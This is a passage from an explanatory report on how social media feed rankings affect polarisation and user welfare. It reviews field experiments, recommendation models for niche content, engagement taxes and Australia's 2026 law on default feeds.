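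The second rule gives more influence to people who often like and share. A click from someone who likes or shares half of what they open adds an average of 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51 to an article's popularity. A click from someone who does so 35% of the time adds an average of 36. Under the neutral rule, each click would add 1.

Left-leaning and right-leaning readers clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side than under the neutral rule. Most of the additional clicks replaced clicks on centrist articles. On the list for right-leaning readers, far-right articles ranked 3.2 on average, compared with 7.7 under the neutral rule. Centrists' clicks did not change significantly.

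The experiment is good evidence that strong partisans can change what milder ones read, but it does not isolate the effect of rewarding engagement, because the researchers changed personalisation at the same time. Their simulations suggest that the change in personalisation mattered more. Even the neutral rule ranked articles by clicks, which are a form of engagement. The experiment also had only three independent lists for each topic and rule, too few to test whether differences between whole lists were statistically significant. Participants had to open one article each time, so they could not leave or ignore the news, and the researchers did not measure whether participants' opinions changed.

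### Why the results differ

The table sets out what each study compared.

| Study | Platform and period | Comparison | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, 2023 | The same user's ratings of two feeds | One survey |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm switched off or left on | Up to three months |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Algorithm switched on or off, or left unchanged | Seven weeks |
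| Epstein and colleagues | X, 2024 | Users' values and those the algorithm promoted | One collection of feeds and the following 24 hours |
| D'Ignazi and colleagues | Experimental news site, 2025 | Two ranking rules | One visit |

Switching the algorithm off left political attitudes unchanged on Facebook, Instagram and X. The results from Meta's platforms and X seem to conflict because only the X experiment also included switching the algorithm on. Nobody knows whether switching it on for Facebook users in 2020 would have changed their views.

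The choice of outcome also matters, because a study that measures only polarisation could miss a real political effect. Switching on X's algorithm changed opinions about Ukraine and Trump but did not affect partisanship or affective polarisation. People may stay loyal to a party for decades, but they form opinions about current events as the news arrives.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that moving hostile political posts up or down X's feed for a week changed how people felt about the other party. A chronological feed is a less precise treatment because it removes some hostile posts but also a lot of other content.

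Timing probably explains part of the difference between Milli and colleagues' results and those of the longer experiments. Participants in the Milli study described their feelings about the other side right after reading each tweet. The Meta and X surveys asked about general attitudes weeks later, when a brief irritation might have passed.

The algorithms also differed. According to *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a commentary on the Meta studies, Facebook's ranking showed people less political content from like-minded sources than a chronological feed did. X's algorithm gave an especially large boost to activists from the reader's own side. A company can also change its algorithm during a study without telling outside researchers.

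Facebook and Instagram have also changed a great deal since 2020. *The Missing Link* reports that only 17% of content on Facebook and 7% on Instagram now comes from friends or accounts that people follow. Switching to a chronological feed of followed accounts would now remove most of what people see, so the 2020 results may be of little use in predicting the effects of such a switch today.

### What happens to the supply of content

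In these studies, as in the small trial of quality ranking described earlier, both feeds drew on the same content, so the results cannot show how a ranking changes what creators make.

Suppose that 10% of posts would be hostile if no platform ranked by engagement. Under engagement ranking, creators who want attention raise this to 15%, and the ranked feed shows 20%. An experiment that compares this feed with a chronological one will find a difference of 5 percentage points, although engagement ranking is responsible for 10.

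The accounts people follow create a similar problem. Gauthier and colleagues found that a chronological feed contains posts from accounts the algorithm once recommended, so it does not show what people would have chosen without ranking. Milli and colleagues mention both problems and think the long-term effects on anger and partisanship may be larger than those they measured.

The missing effect could raise or lower user utility, because ranking may also have helped good creators find an audience and keep posting. In that case, people with chronological feeds would benefit from ranking even though their own feeds don't use it.

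## What platforms lose by ranking for other goals

A platform is more likely to adopt a better ranking if it loses little by doing so. How much it loses depends on what the new ranking optimizes for and how much of the old ranking it keeps.

### When clicks hide how much people care

In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) study a platform whose users have perfect self-control. In their model, engagement is a misleading measure only because it records whether users chose an item, not how much they valued it.

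In each period, the platform shows a user two items, and the user picks the better one or does something else. A popular item is worth V_P to everyone. A niche item is worth (1 − p)/p to a small share of users, p, and −1 to the rest, so its average value is zero. If one user in a thousand is a fan, a niche item is worth 999 to that person. The value of every option also varies randomly, so people who dislike niche items occasionally pick one. If the two items have base values V₁ and V₂, then

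chance that the user picks one of them = (e^V₁ + e^V₂) ÷ (1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂)

expected utility = ln(1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂).

The table applies these formulas with V_P = 1 and one fan per thousand users.

| Items shown | Engagement, most users | Utility, most users | Engagement, fans | Utility, fans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular | 84% | 1.86 | 84% | 1.86 |
| One of each | 76% | 1.41 | 100% | 999 |
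| Two niche | 42% | 0.55 | 100% | 999.7 |

Showing a niche item to one of its fans raises that person's utility several hundredfold but their engagement by only 16 percentage points. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement never shows anyone a niche item.

Their alternative, called PEAR, works as follows:

1. The platform starts with the belief that each user has a probability p of being a fan, and shows one item of each type.
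2. It updates this belief after each choice, using Bayes' rule. Picking the niche item raises the probability, and anything else lowers it.
3. It keeps showing one of each while the probability is at least p. If the probability drops below p, it shows only popular items from then on.

Fans almost always pick the niche item, so a user who passes it up once is almost certainly not a fan. Other users pick it 9% of the time, so the test lasts an average of 1.1 periods for them. Each of those periods lowers the platform's engagement by 9 percentage points. Testing with two niche items would lower it by 42 points, so keeping a popular item on the screen does much to limit the loss.

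The next table compares PEAR with always showing popular items when V_P = 1 and fans are extremely rare. The discount factor measures how much the platform values later periods.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform therefore loses almost nothing. It may even gain, because fans use the platform more once it has found them. With a discount factor of 0.99, PEAR produces more engagement than the popular-only policy if fans make up at least about 0.6% of users.

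The large gains in utility are less certain, because the model assumes that the fewer fans a niche item has, the more each fan values it. If 1% of users were fans and the item were worth 5 to each of them, PEAR would raise average utility by less than 2%. It would still be worth using, since engagement would hardly change.

PEAR also requires V_P and p, which platforms rarely know. Besbes and colleagues therefore test a simpler rule, DICE, which requires neither. It shows one item of each type for a fixed number of periods, counts which type the user chose more often, and shows only that type afterwards. In simulations with a range of distributions for the value of niche items, DICE often produced a large gain in utility for a small loss of engagement. The length of the trial matters because the decision is permanent. In the example above, a one-period trial would leave 9% of ordinary users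 with only niche items, compared with about 2% after a five-period trial.

Neither rule would help with moreish content, because both treat a choice as evidence of what the user wants.

### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

The largest test of alternative rankings ran during the 2024 American presidential election. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 9,386 people who installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among research teams. The table describes the alternatives and gives their effects on affective polarisation in standard deviations.

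| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant | Up |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 | Up |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that broke political stereotypes, such as a liberal sceptical of immigration | Not significant | Up |
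| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value | Not significant | Down |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics | −0.044 | Up |

On average, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change reverses about two and a half years of growth. People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own.

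The loss in engagement was small. Active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X. Someone who used all three would spend about 15 seconds less a day on them. The extension left advertisements where they were, so these changes probably roughly reflect changes in advertising revenue. The researchers had also planned to measure engagement per post viewed, but a software fault spoiled the early view counts on Facebook, so they used the total number of likes, shares and other actions as their second measure.

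The increase on X is the most surprising result, and *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a summary by the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team, says the reason is unknown. X may not have been maximising time spent, since a ranking built partly to provoke replies need not be the one that keeps people on the platform longest.

However, participants' answers to questions about their experience were slightly worse under the new rankings, by 0.038 standard deviations, even though their visits to X were longer. The questions covered whether they had recently had a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world. Most of the decline came from the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes versions. The version that moved toxic posts down had no significant effect on these answers and reduced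 polarisation, so it seems the best of the five.

These findings are less firm than the size of the study suggests. The researchers chose ten main outcomes in advance and found no significant change in most of them, including wellbeing, political knowledge and support for political violence. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have a 40% chance of producing at least one. The result on polarisation only just meets the 5% standard. All five estimates point the same way, which adds some support, but the five groups share one comparison group, so the estimates are not independent. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though those in the comparison group were as likely to drop out as the others.

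The study ran for six months, but most of the rankings started later than planned. The rankings that added posts did not start on Facebook until 21 October. Participants also had to use the platforms on a computer, and the extension could not change the feeds on their phones.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking, because it would cover phones, less polarised people would share less polarising material, and creators would adapt. But creators' adaptation could also weaken the effect. For example, the researchers had planned to reward nuance but dropped that measure because their software mostly responded to the length of comments. If a platform had ranked posts by that measure, creators would have learned to write at length.

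### Whether harm sells

Two other experiments also found small effects, and the three estimates are reasonably close given how different the designs were. Stray and colleagues report that Piccardi and colleagues' reranking of hostile political posts on X changed the gap in warmth between the parties by 2.1 points after ten days. In the other experiment, subscribing to news outlets from the other side on Facebook narrowed the gap by 0.96 points.

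One-off exercises, such as watching a video or talking to someone, narrow the gap by 5.4 points on average, but the effect wears off. A ranking can keep working for as long as the platform uses it.

Some evidence suggests that platforms would lose more by reducing harmful content. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from users to test whether such content attracts engagement. Two of them also worked on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, whose paper cites the experiment as causal evidence that it does. If so, a platform that reduces toxicity should expect to lose some engagement.

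The two experiments' results are compatible because they changed feeds in different ways. Suppose five posts in a feed of 50 are toxic. Hiding them leaves 45 posts and gives users who enjoy arguments less to do. Moving them down keeps all 50 and puts more constructive posts at the top, which may keep other users on the platform longer. The first experiment is a better guide to what a platform loses by removing toxic content, and the second to what it loses by making that content less prominent.

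### Ranking by what people say

Platforms can also rank by users' answers to survey questions. They cannot ask everyone about every post, so the usual approach is to ask a small sample, train a model to predict the answers, and add the predictions to the ranking score:

score = predicted engagement + w × predicted chance of a good answer.

In the first section's example, a contentious post scored 0.24 and a milder one 0.20. If 30% of readers would say the contentious post was worth their time and 60% would say the same of the milder one, the milder post ranks first whenever w exceeds about 0.13. A small weight can therefore change the order when engagement scores are close, which is also when the platform loses the least engagement from the change.

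The main difficulty with surveys is that too few people answer them. A hundred replies to a yes-or-no question give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and reducing that to 1 point takes 10,000 replies. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge put one short survey a week into people's feeds and found no significant differences between rankings, possibly because few people replied. Surveys are therefore more useful for training a model or comparing two versions of a feed than for judging individual posts.

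Software can replace respondents. For Diverse Approval, a language model estimated from 1 to 5 how much an average Republican and an average Democrat would value each post. A post needed at least 3 from both, so one rated 5 and 2 was excluded. Its final score was the lower of the two ratings. This method is cheap and covers every post, but the researchers did not systematically check the estimates against the opinions of real Republicans and Democrats.

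A platform that uses surveys must also decide what to ask. Add News reduced polarisation but made people's reported experience worse, so a platform that ranked by reported experience would have abandoned it. A ranking that serves each user's own wishes may differ from one that serves society, and a survey about users' wishes does not measure the effect on society.

### Why a chronological feed costs more

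In September 2026, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, gave a much higher estimate of the loss from changing the ranking. He told Australian journalists that engagement can fall by up to 50% when users turn off recommendations, and that satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He said chronological feeds fill up with posts from companies, brands and publishers.

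Constantin replies that less time on the platform is what Australian legislators want. That is a fair answer to the engagement figure, but not to the satisfaction figure, which is closer to user utility. The stronger reasons for caution are that Mosseri's company profits from the ranking and that "as much as 50%" describes the largest fall, not the average. The claim is still plausible, because Facebook and Instagram users in Guess and colleagues' experiment also spent much less time on the platforms when their feeds were chronological.

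Mosseri's point about brands follows from arithmetic. If someone follows 50 friends who each post once a week and ten brands that each post five times a day, the friends produce about seven posts a day and the brands produce 50, so brands fill 88% of a chronological feed. Constantin points out that brands post so much partly because Instagram's ranking rewarded them for it, and they would not stop as soon as one user switched the ranking off.

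A chronological feed drops the goal of engagement, removes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and stops using any predictions, including those that would have put a close friend's news at the top. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge mostly kept the platforms' selection of posts and changed the goal used to rank some of them. It therefore provides little evidence about what platforms would lose by switching to a chronological feed, and Mosseri's figures provide little evidence about what they would lose by redesigning their ranking.

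The two losses can differ greatly, as in the earlier example of a feed with four attributes. The platform in that example maximises the sum of advertising revenue and engagement quality, while users also care about diversity and community well-being.

| Feed | Revenue plus engagement quality | Platform's loss | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully optimised for the platform | 14.1 | 0% | 14.1 |
| Slightly redesigned | 14 | 1% | 16 |
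| Redesigned further | 12 | 15% | 19.5 |
| Best for users | 10 | 29% | 20 |
| Chronological | 2 | 86% | 16 |

The slight redesign and the chronological feed are equally good for users, but the platform loses 1% with the redesign and 86% with the chronological feed. The first step away from a maximum nearly always causes little loss, and later steps cause more. The small losses in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are consistent with this, but they do not show that a platform could serve its users fully with losses that small.

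### Taxing engagement

If a better ranking remains unprofitable, a government can change how much platforms earn from engagement, as it would with the usage limits and subscriptions discussed earlier. For example, it could tax engagement, though the effect depends on how the tax is designed.

A flat tax on revenue may not change which session length a platform prefers. Suppose a platform earns 1 unit of revenue for each item that users watch and can lengthen the average session from 10 items to 14. Without a tax, it earns 14 instead of 10. With a 20% tax, it keeps 11.2 instead of 8, so it still prefers the longer session.

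If the government charges 1.1 for each item by which the average session exceeds 10, a session of 14 items earns the platform 14 − 4.4 = 9.6. This is less than the 10 it earns from a session of 10 items, so the platform does not change its feed. The table shows how the charge affects users under the three changes in the model of sessions, each of which lengthens the session to 14 items.

| Change available to the platform | Utility without the tax | Utility with the tax |
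|---|---|---|
| Only more moreish | 1 | 5 |
| More moreish and more enjoyable | 4.2 | 5 |
| Better content | 7.4 | 5 |

The tax prevents the improvement as well as the harmful changes because it falls on all long sessions alike. A charge of 1.1 for each unwanted item would still make the first two changes unprofitable, since each brings four unwanted items, but it would not affect better content, which brings none. However, the tax authority would need to know which items were unwanted, which the platform itself cannot observe.

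A tax on each unit of engagement also affects creators. In the first section's example of quality and bait, the platform earned 1 per unit of engagement and passed half of it on to creators. With a tax of 0.4 per unit, it would pass on 0.3 instead of 0.5, and creators would make less of everything. This would shrink the user's loss from 0.5 to 0.3 if bait costs half as much as quality, but shrink the user's gain from 0.25 to 0.15 if bait costs twice as much. A government would therefore need to know which case applies before setting a rate.

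### Australia's rule on default feeds

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the lower house and 36 to 23 in the Senate (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*, 2026). The Act mainly requires online services to prevent foreseeable harm. It also lets users opt out of algorithmic feeds and requires platforms to assess their risks in writing every year (Smalley, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, 2026).

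The Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026), published with the draft law in September, explains that platforms must notify new and existing users and ask them to choose a default feed. Users over 16 can accept personal recommendations or see only the friends and creators they follow. After the vote, GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) described a 12-month transition, after which the user's choice would apply each time they signed in.

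The government's announcement specifies which accounts appear in the feed but not the order of their posts, though people often describe this as a right to a chronological feed. If the detailed rules leave the order open, Instagram could still rank posts from followed accounts and put friends above brands. That would address much of Mosseri's complaint, and his figures would then overstate the loss. Platforms could also keep ranking those posts by predicted engagement.

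A choice between two feeds is cruder than the redesigned rankings. Scimex's *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws* (2026), a collection of expert reactions to the draft, includes the objection that an all-or-nothing opt-out leaves no room for mixed feeds. Someone who wants recommendations for recipes but not for politics would have to accept both or neither. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Australia's proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback* that Mosseri was still opposing parts of the rules in late October.

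Platforms' response will depend partly on the penalties. The draft capped penalties at 109 million Australian dollars (about 72 million US dollars). An amendment by the Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, raised the cap to 5% of a company's global revenue. The Act also lets users sue, as Stan (2026) reported in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*.

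The increase in the maximum fine could decide whether compliance pays. A hypothetical company might have global revenue of $100 billion, including $2 billion from Australia. If a quarter of its Australian users opt out, roughly the share of Gauthier and colleagues' participants who were already using X's chronological feed, and revenue from them halves, compliance costs $250 million a year. That is more than a single fine of $72 million. But if the new maximum of $5 billion applies to breaches of the feed rule, a 5% chance of paying it would be enough to make compliance worthwhile.

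The rule could still change before it has much effect. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, calls the Act a threat to free speech and has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The American ambassador has objected that large penalties will lead platforms to censor lawful posts. Both objections concern the duty to prevent harm more than the choice of feed.

Comparing people who opt out of the ranked feed with everyone else will reveal little about the effect of the choice, because those who opt out will be the people who most wanted to leave. A regulator could learn more by having platforms send the notification to randomly chosen users a few months early, then surveying both groups before the rest receive it.
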